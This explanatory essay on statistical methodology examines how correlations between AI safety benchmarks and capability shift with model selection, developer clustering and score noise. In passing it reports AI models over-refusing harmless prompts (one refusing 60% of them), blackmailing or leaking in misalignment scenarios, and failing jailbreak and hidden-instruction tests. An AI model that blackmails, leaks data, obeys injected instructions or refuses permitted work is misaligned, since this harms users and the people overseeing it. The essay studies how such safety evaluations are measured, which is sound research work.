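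Removing one or two models can change a correlation substantially, as in the scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models. The Spearman correlation between AgentHarm safety and the developers' own GPQA results is about 0.11. Without Mistral-Nemo, the sign reverses and the correlation is −0.02. Without Llama-3.1-8B, it is 0.29. Without both Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku, it is 0.46, which is above the 40% threshold that Ren and colleagues use.

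Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku are among the four weakest models on GPQA but have the two highest AgentHarm scores. If the relationship were a straight line, removing them would narrow the range of capability and should weaken the correlation, but the correlation becomes much stronger. They may score so well because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, which helps weak models. Claude-3-Haiku may also refuse too readily, since in a separate test it refused 60% of harmless prompts that merely looked dangerous. Neither explanation is a good reason to delete a model. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations. An analyst who wants to know about models good enough to work as agents could justify a minimum capability level, but should set it before looking at the safety scores.

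When capability comes from a public leaderboard, the result can also depend on which votes are included. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. This matters much more for the leaderboard than for a correlation, because swapping two neighbouring models in a panel of 26 changes the Spearman correlation by at most 0.017.

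### From 21 models to 40

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens when more models are included, because they reran two of their outside tests on new models, mostly with the same procedure.

| | Original panel | Enlarged panel | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | +0.27 (−0.25 to 0.78) |
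| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 (−0.14 to 0.69) |

From the original panel, a reader could have concluded that more capable models are more prone to blackmail and leaking, and that capability is unrelated to jailbreak safety. Both conclusions look doubtful on the enlarged panel. However, the intervals for both changes in correlation include zero, so the changes may only reflect imprecise estimates. Wang and colleagues computed these intervals with a bootstrap that accounts for the overlap between the panels, since the enlarged one contains all the original models.

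Because of this overlap, the pooled figure of −0.16 understates how differently the new models behaved. With capability rescaled on the pooled panel, the correlation is −0.45 for the 21 original models and +0.07 for the 19 new ones. That gap is about 1.6 standard errors on the Fisher scale, suggestive but not conclusive. Among the new models, the correlation is +0.54 for the six from the first batch and +0.01 for the 13 from the second. With only six models, a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a wide range of true correlations, including a fairly strong negative one.

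Before collecting the second batch, Wang and colleagues predicted that the pooled correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude the earlier value of −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to 0.22, still includes −0.44. They describe the result as a test of sensitivity to the choice of models rather than an independent confirmation, because the pooled panel includes the models that prompted the question.

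They also tested whether a different mix of developers explains the shift by repeatedly drawing 21 models from the enlarged pool, with the same number from each developer as in the original panel. If the mix were responsible, these subsets should have had correlations near the original −0.44. Their median correlation was −0.17, and the middle half ranged from −0.27 to −0.08, so the developer mix does not explain the shift by itself. The new models might behave differently because they are newer, but this can't be distinguished from chance with the available data.

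In an earlier step, Wang and colleagues followed up a capability-adjusted correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaking across 18 models. The correlation fell to 0.23 on all 25 models that qualified after the first batch. This was below the 0.30 threshold they had set for continuing, and they ran no new models on R-Judge after that.

### Base models and chat models

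Many of Ren and colleagues' chat models are tuned versions of their base models, so comparing the two panels shows what changes when the training differs but the developers and range of sizes stay roughly the same.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthful | 74.7% | 32.8% |
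| TruthfulQA, written answers: informative | −49.1% | 23.1% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: both combined | 49.6% | 72.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous (bias when the facts are unclear) | 30.8% | −37.3% |

Sycophancy worsens with capability by the same amount among base models and chat models, which makes this one of the more robust results in the study. The truthfulness score's correlation with capability depends heavily on which models are included. Among base models it is almost as high as a capability test's, but among chat models it falls below the 40% threshold. When the score also requires informative answers, the correlation is higher for chat models than for base models.

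One possible reason is that the test counts an answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. Among base models, stronger ones gave more truthful and less informative answers, which may mean they were noncommittal more often. Among chat models, both scores rose modestly with capability.

The correlations for CrowS-Pairs and BBQ Ambiguous change sign between the base and chat panels. All four values are within ±40%, so Ren and colleagues would call both benchmarks low-correlation on either panel, but the panels give opposite answers about whether bias gets better or worse as models improve. These gaps are about two standard errors wide if the panels are treated as independent, and they are among the most noticeable in a long list, so some of them are probably partly chance. People mostly use chat models, so the chat panel is the natural one for questions about deployed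 systems. The base panel is more useful for studying the effect of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on raw text) by itself.

### Models that drop out because of how they behave

Researchers can also drop a model from a panel because its answers are unusable. If this happens more often with some kinds of models than others, the remaining panel differs systematically from the planned one.

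InjecAgent, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, scores only valid outputs. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and correlated with capability at 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B gave 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score would be 12.3% if all the invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 73.7% if they all counted as safe. The score for o3-mini, which gave 300 valid outputs, is 87.3% either way. Invalid outputs therefore add uncertainty mostly for the weaker models, which also account for much of the spread in capability.

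Wang and colleagues recomputed their adjusted correlations under three conventions for handling invalid outputs. The correlation between InjecAgent and success on retail tasks was 0.16 when they ignored invalid outputs, 0.09 when they counted them as safe and 0.30 when they counted them as attacks. None of their conclusions changed, mainly because none of these correlations was statistically significant to begin with.

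Wang and colleagues also excluded some strong models. GPT-5 gave valid verdicts on only 20.1% of the R-Judge records, short of the 90% required for that benchmark. They dropped Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models from the enlarged panel because the models gave usable answers on fewer than half of the capability questions or produced reasoning that never ended. The exclusion rules ignored how safe a model was, so the researchers could not choose models to suit a result. The excluded models may still differ from the rest.

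AgentHarm requires a model to repeatedly call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B gave no valid result. Wang and colleagues tested how much these gaps could affect their strongest finding, the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. They gave the two models every pair of safety values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and recomputed the correlation for each of the 101 × 101 pairs. The results ranged from 0.46 to 0.78.

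The two missing models could not have reversed the finding, whatever they scored, but they could have made it much less certain. Without them, the interval from resampling whole developers excluded zero. With both scores set to 0.90, it runs from −0.22 to 0.90. A score of 0.90 is plausible for two fairly weak models on a benchmark that counts failure as safe, given that Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89.

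Including only models that have every score can also change the correlation. The adjusted correlation between InjecAgent and avoiding blackmail or leaking is 0.28 over the 21 models with both scores, but 0.47 over the 18 models that completed all three main agent-safety benchmarks. The other three models were excluded only because they had no score on the third benchmark, which this correlation doesn't use.

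### The same answers, scored differently

Even when the models and their answers are fixed, the analyst has to choose how to turn the answers into a safety score. For R-Judge, Wang and colleagues calculated four scores from the same answers. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels as safe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it labels as unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1, the benchmark's official score, combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

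Across 20 models, R-Judge's correlation with MMLU is 0.16 when R-Judge is scored by specificity and 0.76 when it is scored by F1. By Ren and colleagues' standard, the specificity score would count as distinct from capability, and the F1 score would count as hard to tell from a capability test.

Specificity and recall each measure only one kind of error, so a model can get a perfect score on either without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. Always answering "safe" gives a specificity of 1, and always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1. F1 has a milder form of the same weakness. When a share π of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this policy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as random guessing. Balanced accuracy is therefore the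 easiest of the four to defend as a measure of recognising risk, and its correlation with MMLU is 0.71.

BBQ, a test of bias in question answering, has the same problem on a larger scale. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with capability is −37.3% on questions where the context leaves the answer open and 76.8% on questions where the context settles it. Using a different panel, Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. They also found that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Agreement between such different panels is stronger evidence than either result alone.

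### Specification curves

A specification curve shows how the correlation varies across all these choices. The analyst lists every defensible option for which models to include, which capability test to use, how to treat invalid outputs and which safety score to compute. They then compute the correlation for every combination, sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them, with marks under each point to show which options produced it. Four safety scores, three capability scores, two panels and three treatments of invalid outputs already make 72 combinations.

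The R-Judge results give a small example, with four safety scores and two capability tests.

| Correlation | R-Judge score | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | specificity | GPQA |
| 0.16 | specificity | MMLU |
| 0.32 | recall | GPQA |
| 0.40 | recall | MMLU |
| 0.49 | balanced accuracy | GPQA |
| 0.62 | F1 | GPQA |
| 0.71 | balanced accuracy | MMLU |
| 0.76 | F1 | MMLU |

All eight correlations are positive, but the choice of score and test largely determines their size. The correlation is higher with MMLU than with GPQA for every score, though the choice of score matters more than the choice of test. Balanced accuracy, the only acceptable score if one accepts the reasons above, gives correlations of 0.49 with GPQA and 0.71 with MMLU.

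Including weak options in the curve makes a solid result look fragile, and leaving out inconvenient ones makes a fragile result look solid, so the analyst should choose the list of options before seeing any correlations. The share of points above some line shouldn't be read as a probability, because every point comes from the same 20 models and an unusual panel can shift the whole curve. A permutation test can account for this if it recomputes the entire curve, not just one correlation, after each shuffle.

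Sometimes the sign of the correlation depends on the metric. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail or leaking over 18 models is 0.41 when R-Judge is scored by specificity, 0.19 by balanced accuracy, −0.29 by F1 and −0.46 by recall. A paper that reported only specificity and one that reported only recall would each have a finding to discuss, but with opposite signs.

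## What changes when many of the models come from the same developer?

The intervals so far treat every model as a separate piece of evidence. But developers usually release a model in several sizes, and they train those sizes on much the same text, with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary) and the same safety examples. They also train some models on the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation. If one developer trains its models to refuse unusually often, all of them will score high on refusal tests, and the intervals will count the effect of one decision as several pieces of evidence.

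A model family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their training. Studies usually assign models to families by developer, which is convenient but inexact. For example, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran safety tests on 26 small models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. DeepSeek made one of these by training a Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it has relatives in both the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

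Ren and colleagues chose varied models so that no single architecture would skew their results. Even so, eight of their 26 chat models are Qwen and five are Llama. The rest are three from Mistral, three Falcon, two each from Gemma, Yi and DeepSeek, and one DBRX.

### How many independent models is that?

If the models in each family were exact copies of one another, the panel would hold only as much information as its families. Eight families of equal size would count as eight, but unequal sizes lower the number. The effective number of families is the squared number of models divided by the sum of the squared family sizes:

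26² / (8² + 5² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 676 / 120 ≈ 5.6

Real siblings are only partly alike, so the effective sample size lies somewhere between 5.6 and 26. Survey statisticians estimate it with a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. For the slope or correlation between two scores it is approximately

D = 1 + (m′ − 1) × ICCx × ICCy

m′ is the average, across models, of the size of each model's family, which is 120/26, or about 4.6. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the scores of two models picked at random from the same family. ICCx is the ICC for capability scores, and ICCy is the ICC for the part of safety scores that capability doesn't predict. The effective sample size is the number of models divided by D.

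The formula multiplies the two ICCs because grouping makes a slope less reliable only when models from the same developer resemble each other on both scores. Suppose a developer's strict refusal training raises the safety scores of all its models by ten points. If those models range from very weak to very strong, the extra points lift both ends of the line equally and don't change the slope. If they are all strong, the extra points look like an effect of capability. The average safety score rises in either case, so its design effect, 1 + (m′ − 1) × ICCy, includes only the ICC for safety.

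The capability scores that Ren and colleagues published vary mostly within developers, which gives their panel some protection against the effects of clustering. The Qwen models alone run from −7.56 to 2.46, about four fifths of the whole panel's range. Differences between developers account for 37% of the variance in capability, but randomly assigning the models to eight groups of the same sizes would produce about 28%. The intraclass correlation of capability within developers (ICCx) is about 0.15, or 0.11 using ranks.

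The best available guide to ICCy is the enlarged panel of Wang and colleagues. Using the 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each, they removed the part of each safety rank that capability predicts and measured how much of the remaining variation was between developers. The share was 51% for avoiding blackmail or leaking and 67% for jailbreak safety. Correcting for the number of groups gives effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57. When they left out one developer at a time, these effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 and from 0.41 to 0.69, respectively.

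Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking at a rate of 0.99, compared with 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. On the same panel, capability accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the blackmail ranks and 12% in the jailbreak ranks, based on the squared correlations. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the developer causes the difference, since their capability score may miss relevant abilities and each developer contributes few models.

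The table uses the larger effect size, 0.57, for a panel with the family sizes of Ren and colleagues. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which each developer's models are similar in strength, which would raise ICCx to perhaps 0.60.

| Panel of 26 models | Design effect | Effective models | 95% interval around 0.40 | 95% interval around 0.82 (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models independent | 1.00 | 26 | 0.00 to 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
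| Full range of sizes per developer (ICCx 0.15) | 1.31 | 20 | −0.07 to 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| Similar strength within each developer (ICCx 0.60) | 2.24 | 12 | −0.26 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.96 |

The range of model sizes in this panel considerably limits the effect of grouping by developer. Grouping reduces the effective sample for a correlation by about six models, and the ETHICS result stays clearly above the 40% line. Grouping would affect an average safety score far more, because with the same ICCy its design effect is 3.1 and the 26 models are equivalent to only eight or nine independent ones. A panel made up only of each developer's strongest recent models loses most of the protection that the range of sizes provides.

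The formula also assumes that safety rises with capability at the same rate in every family. If the rate differs, a wide range of sizes no longer helps much.

### Correlations within and between families

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge.

| Family | Capability scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 30, 25, 20 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 | 50, 45, 40 |
| R | 7, 8, 9 | 70, 65, 60 |

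Within each family, the stronger model is always less safe, so the correlation is −1. Average capability and average safety rise together across families, so the correlation between families is +1. The Pearson correlation across all nine models is 0.84, and an analyst who ignored the families would conclude that capability makes models safer. This pattern could arise if the developers with the strongest models also spent the most on safety training, while scaling up any one training method made a model more likely to misbehave.

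The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two:

r = √(Bx × By) × r_between + √((1 − Bx) × (1 − By)) × r_within

where Bx and By are the shares of the variance in capability and safety that lie between families. In the example they are 0.90 and 0.94, so the weights are 0.92 and 0.08. In the chat panel of Ren and colleagues, Bx is 0.37. For a safety benchmark with half of its variance between developers, the weights would be 0.43 and 0.56, so the overall figure would blend the two correlations almost equally.

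A developer that makes a model larger and advertises the higher safety score as progress is exploiting the correlation within its own family of models. A customer choosing among developers instead needs to know how safety and capability go together across families.

Real data can look like the invented example. AgentHarm safety and GPQA scores have a correlation of about 0.11 over 18 models. Yet the two scores rank the six OpenAI models in exactly the same order, from GPT-4o-mini at the bottom to o3-mini at the top, and rank the three Llama models in exactly opposite orders. By chance, six models would be ranked in the same order one time in 720, and three models in opposite orders one time in six. Such patterns are easy to find when one looks for them, so this one is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. One possible reason for the difference is that the weakest Llama model gains from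 AgentHarm's credit for failed attempts, whereas the OpenAI models may all be competent enough for the score to reflect refusals.

Wang and colleagues report correlations within each of the six developers that have at least four models in the enlarged panel.

| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
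| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |

The averages are close to the overall correlations of +0.34 and −0.16, but no single developer's value is near them. On these numbers, more capable OpenAI models are less prone to blackmail, while more capable Mistral models are more prone to it.

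Each of these correlations is very uncertain, though. Two unrelated scores compared across four models have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 one time in 12, and none of the 12 values in the table is significant by itself in a two-sided test at the 5% level. By a rough chi-squared calculation, if capability and safety were unrelated within every developer, the blackmail column would vary this much about 6% of the time and the jailbreak column about 19% of the time. The correlations may differ between developers, but the data from this panel aren't enough to establish that they do.

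If the slopes do differ between families, the table above overstates the effective sample sizes. Combining the within-family slopes gives the most weight to the family with the widest range of capability. In the chat panel of Ren and colleagues, Qwen would get 54% of the weight, Llama 17%, Falcon 14% and the others 6% or less. By the same arithmetic as before, the effective sample size would be about three families rather than 20 models.

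### Leaving out one developer

The simplest check is to remove one developer's models, recompute the correlation, and repeat for every developer. Wang and colleagues did this for most of their results.

| Correlation | All developers | Range when one is left out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge F1 and MMLU | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy and MMLU | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| R-Judge specificity and GPQA | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.21 |
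| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The strong correlations with MMLU do not depend on any one developer, but the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm does. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither its early value of −0.64 nor its later value near zero describes models in general. The correlation between AgentHarm and GPQA is just as sensitive to which developers are included. In the published scores, it falls from 0.11 to −0.28 without Mistral's three models and rises to 0.37 without Meta's three.

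As with leaving out single models, the range of results from leaving out each developer is not a confidence interval, but a jackknife over developers can turn those results into a standard error. One result is reported in enough detail to do this, the gap of about 1.00, mentioned earlier, between capability's correlation with success on retail tasks and its correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking. Leaving out each of the nine developers in turn gave gaps of 0.96, 1.01, 0.90, 1.13, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 1.16 and 0.95. The squared deviations from their mean add up to 0.064. Multiplying by 8/9 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.24. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 0.53 to 1.47, which is far wider than the range from 0.90 to 1.16 but still well above zero.

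### Resampling whole developers

A cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap but resamples whole families instead of single models. Wang and colleagues used it on their strongest adjusted result, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety, based on 19 models from eight developers.

1. Draw eight developers at random, with replacement.
2. Include every model of each developer drawn. If a developer comes up twice, include its models twice.
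3. Rank the models again, adjust for capability and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat, and read off the 95% interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

Resampling the eight developers with replacement can produce only 6,435 different combinations, so a computer can go through all of them and weight each by its probability. The resulting interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The standard formula, which treats the 19 models as independent, gives about 0.33 to 0.90.

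Wang and colleagues published the same kind of interval for their other adjusted correlations, shown here next to the intervals from the standard formula.

| Adjusted correlation | Estimate | Models treated as independent | Developers resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and jailbreak safety | 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.97 |
| InjecAgent and jailbreak safety | 0.21 | −0.26 to 0.60 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
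| R-Judge specificity and jailbreak safety | −0.11 | −0.54 to 0.36 | −0.73 to 0.56 |
| AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail or leaking | 0.13 | −0.36 to 0.56 | −0.39 to 0.59 |
| InjecAgent and avoiding blackmail or leaking | 0.28 | −0.19 to 0.65 | −0.30 to 0.57 |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaking | 0.37 | −0.12 to 0.71 | −0.16 to 0.74 |

Resampling developers widens the jailbreak intervals by 20% to 45% but the blackmail intervals by less than 10%. The design effect predicts this pattern because developers differ more on jailbreak safety than on blackmail.

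Grouping models by developer can also change whether a result counts as significant. AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak safety is 0.59 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail. When Wang and colleagues resample models, the interval for this difference is 0.07 to 1.10. When they resample developers, the lower end of the interval is 0.00.

### Why eight developers are too few

A cluster bootstrap approximates uncertainty well when there are many clusters, but here there are only eight developers. OpenAI supplies six of the 19 models behind the correlation of 0.72, yet about a third of the resamples contain no OpenAI model. An average resample includes only five different developers, and the number of models in a resample ranges from eight to 48. The ends of the interval therefore depend heavily on a few unusual combinations of developers. For this reason, Wang and colleagues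 present their developer intervals as descriptive rather than as a calibrated test.

Economists met the same problem with data grouped by state or school. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, showed that standard tests reject a true null hypothesis too often when there are only about five to 30 clusters, for example in 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%. They recommended bootstrap methods that bring the error rate close to the intended level, in particular the wild cluster bootstrap. Applied to a safety–capability slope, it works like this:

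1. Fit a model in which capability has no effect, and record each safety score's deviation from the prediction.
2. Toss a coin for each developer. On tails, reverse the sign of the deviations of all its models.
3. Add the deviations back to the predictions to get artificial safety scores, leaving the capability scores as they were.
4. Compute the slope and divide it by a standard error that allows for grouping.
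5. Repeat for every combination of coin tosses. The p-value is the share of results at least as far from zero as the real one.

Every resample includes every model, so no developer drops out. The deviations of models from the same developer change sign together, so the artificial data also keep whatever those models share.

The number of families still limits how small the p-value can be. With eight families there are 256 combinations of coin tosses, and reversing all eight signs gives a result of the same size, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. With five families it is 2/32, or 6.3%, so the result can never be significant at the 5% level, however strong the correlation. The test is also less dependable when one family dominates, as Qwen does in the panel of Ren and colleagues, because a single coin toss then largely determines the result.

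### Shuffling scores within families

The ordinary permutation test shuffles scores among all the models, so its result can reflect differences between families. A restricted version shuffles scores only within each family, which keeps each family's average fixed and tests only the correlation within families.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran both the ordinary and the restricted test in a study with the same design, though its subject was language transfer rather than safety. Across 21 models from five families, they asked which of four measures of shared processing across languages best predicts how well a model trained on English tasks does them in other languages. One measure, based on correlations between individual neurons, had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with performance,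 with p below 0.001 in the ordinary test but 0.40 in the restricted test. Another, based on how often a word's nearest neighbours come from other languages, had a correlation of 0.90 and passed both tests, with p = 0.014 in the restricted one.

After adjustment for model size, both measures still had correlations of 0.84, so an analyst who controlled for size but not for family would have rated them equally good. Holmström and colleagues put the effective sample size for comparisons between families "closer to five" than to 21.

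A restricted test has less power, so a p-value of 0.40 does not prove that there is no relation within families. Families with a single model contribute nothing, because they have no other model to swap scores with. That rules out half of the developers in the 18-model panel of Wang and colleagues, and the test doesn't work on a panel with one model per developer.

### A correlation with vocabulary size

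Shaik and colleagues correlated 13 features of 26 small models with the models' average safety scores. Vocabulary size, the number of distinct units in a model's tokenizer, had by far the strongest correlation (r = 0.67, p = 0.0002). They call these correlations descriptive and make no causal claim.

Models in the same family share a vocabulary size. All four GPT-2 models have 50,257 units, all three SmolLM2 models have 49,152, and the Qwen2.5 models have 151,936 whether they have 0.5 billion parameters or 3 billion. The correlation therefore comes entirely from differences between families. There are only 14 families, so a p-value that treats the 26 models as independent exaggerates the evidence.

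The reported correlation of 0.67 between vocabulary size and safety can be reproduced by averaging the three safety benchmarks for which Shaik and colleagues give per-model scores and taking the seven vocabulary sizes missing from their table from public model documentation. Averaging within each of the 14 model families before correlating gives 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.86 and a p-value of about 0.02. Shaik and colleagues ran 26 tests, covering 13 features and two outcomes. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, the original correlation would still be significant, but the family-level correlation would not.

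The remaining correlation probably reflects other differences between families. The models with the largest vocabularies, Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.2, are recent and have been trained to follow instructions, while GPT-2 and OPT are older and have not. Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base come close to a controlled comparison. They were trained differently, but both have 1.5 billion parameters, the same vocabulary and the same number of layers. Their average safety scores are 0.77 and 0.43, a gap that vocabulary size can't explain.

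### When the data are pairs of models

Some studies compare pairs of models, for example to see whether two models make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They tested whether models whose written answers share less structure, measured by how well a program can compress the answers together, also fail on different questions.

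If the 703 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.08 would be statistically significant. But each model appears in 37 pairs, so one unusual model affects all of them. Tieman and Markou therefore resample the models 2,000 times. Each time, they draw 38 models with replacement, form all pairs of draws except those that match a model with itself, and recompute the correlation.

After adjustment for capability and similarity of meaning, the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, with an average of −0.22. Resampling the models gave intervals that excluded zero on only four of the ten. The reported interval for the average, −0.31 to −0.12, comes from the variation between benchmarks. All ten benchmarks used the same 38 models, so this interval doesn't show how much the average would change with other models.

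### A precedent from biology

Biologists who compare species face the same difficulty. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that species inherit traits from common ancestors, so they aren't independent data points in a correlation between, say, body size and brain size. In his worst case, 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. The two traits are unrelated within each group, but the groups differ on both, so the 40 species show a strong and apparently significant correlation even though there are in effect only two independent data points.

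He solved this by analysing the differences between species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species have evolved separately since they split, so the difference between them is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. The analyst divides each difference by its expected size, which depends on the time since the split, and then correlates the differences in one trait with those in the other. With 40 species on a fully branching tree, this gives 39 independent comparisons.

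An analyst can borrow the idea by correlating the gap in capability between two sibling models with their gap in safety. This removes the effect of whatever the developer gave to both. The full method is harder to transfer because it needs a family tree with known branch lengths, and language models do not form a neat tree. Developers distil each other's models, as in the DeepSeek example, and often train on overlapping text. According to research that Tieman and Markou cite, models from different developers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so even a panel with one model per developer would not be fully independent.

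## What does noise in the scores do to the correlation?

The calculations so far treat every score as exact. But a model's score would change somewhat if the researchers picked other test questions, ran the model again or reworded the prompt. This noise usually makes the correlation between safety and capability look weaker than it is, although errors the two tests share can make it look stronger.

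### The error model

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, splits a measured score into two parts:

X = T + E

A measured score X is the sum of T and E. T is the true score, the average the model would get if the measurement were repeated endlessly, and E is the noise in this one measurement. The noise averages zero, and because it is unrelated to the true score, the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). The score's reliability, R, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models, or Var(T) / Var(X).

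Now suppose that a capability score C and a safety score S each contain noise, and that the two noises are unrelated. The noise then adds nothing to the covariance of C and S, which equals the covariance of their true scores. But a correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, and noise makes both of these larger. The true standard deviation is √R times the measured one, so

r_observed = r_true × √(R_C × R_S)

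Charles Spearman published this result in 1904. It is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

If the true correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for capability and 0.7 for safety, the observed correlation is 0.45 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.36. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low, so noise would make this one look low when its true value is above their cutoff. Comparing more models would not help, because the estimate would converge on 0.36, not 0.45.

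### Noise in capability and noise in safety

Noise in either score shrinks the correlation in the same way, but only noise in the capability score shrinks the slope of safety on capability. That slope is Cov(C, S) / Var(C), so noise in the capability score inflates the denominator, and the observed slope is R_C times the true one. Noise in the safety score changes neither term, so it doesn't bias the slope, but it scatters the points more widely around the line, which widens the confidence interval.

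Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, describes the same bias in astronomy. The slope shrinks by 1% when the noise in the predictor is a tenth as large as the true spread, by 10% when it is a third as large, and by half when the two are equal. Ting simulated a linear relationship with noise as large as the true spread, and neither a straight-line fit nor a neural network with over 4,000 parameters recovered more than about half of the slope. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

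Noise in the safety score also shrinks the slopes that Ren and colleagues use to judge safetywashing, because they first standardise the score, dividing by a standard deviation that includes the noise. A noisy safety benchmark therefore looks less prone to safetywashing on both correlation and slope, whatever it measures. A slope that is too shallow also distorts any adjustment for capability, as the next section explains.

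### Reliability depends on the panel

Reliability compares the noise with the differences between the models, so the same test is less reliable on models that resemble each other. If the true spread of a panel shrinks to a fraction u and the noise stays the same, the new reliability is

R′ = u²R / (u²R + 1 − R)

| Reliability in the full panel | Three quarters of the true spread | Half | A quarter |
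|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

For example, a model that answers 90% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the true scores in a panel have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is about 0.97. Among frontier models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it is about 0.56.

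This loss adds to the one from range restriction. If the true correlation is 0.70 and the reliabilities are 0.95 for capability and 0.90 for safety, the observed correlation across the full panel is 0.65. Halving the true spread of capability lowers the true correlation to 0.44 and the reliabilities to 0.83 and 0.85, so the observed correlation falls to 0.37.

### Estimating reliability

Analysts usually estimate reliability from the test questions, by a split-half analysis:

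1. Divide the questions at random into two halves and score every model on each half.
2. Correlate the two sets of scores across the models.
3. Repeat for many random divisions and average the correlations to get r.
4. Compute 2r / (1 + r), the Spearman–Brown formula, because a full test is less noisy than half a test.

Wang and colleagues did this with 50 random divisions for most of their tests.

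| Test | Models | Correlation between halves | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 21 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| R-Judge F1 | 21 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| InjecAgent | 22 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AgentHarm | 19 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Jailbreak test | 42 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 46 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPQA | 45 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Misalignment scenarios | 22 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

With reliabilities of 0.96 or more, the choice of questions shrinks a correlation by at most about 4%. This supports the paper's conclusion that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the agent-safety benchmarks.

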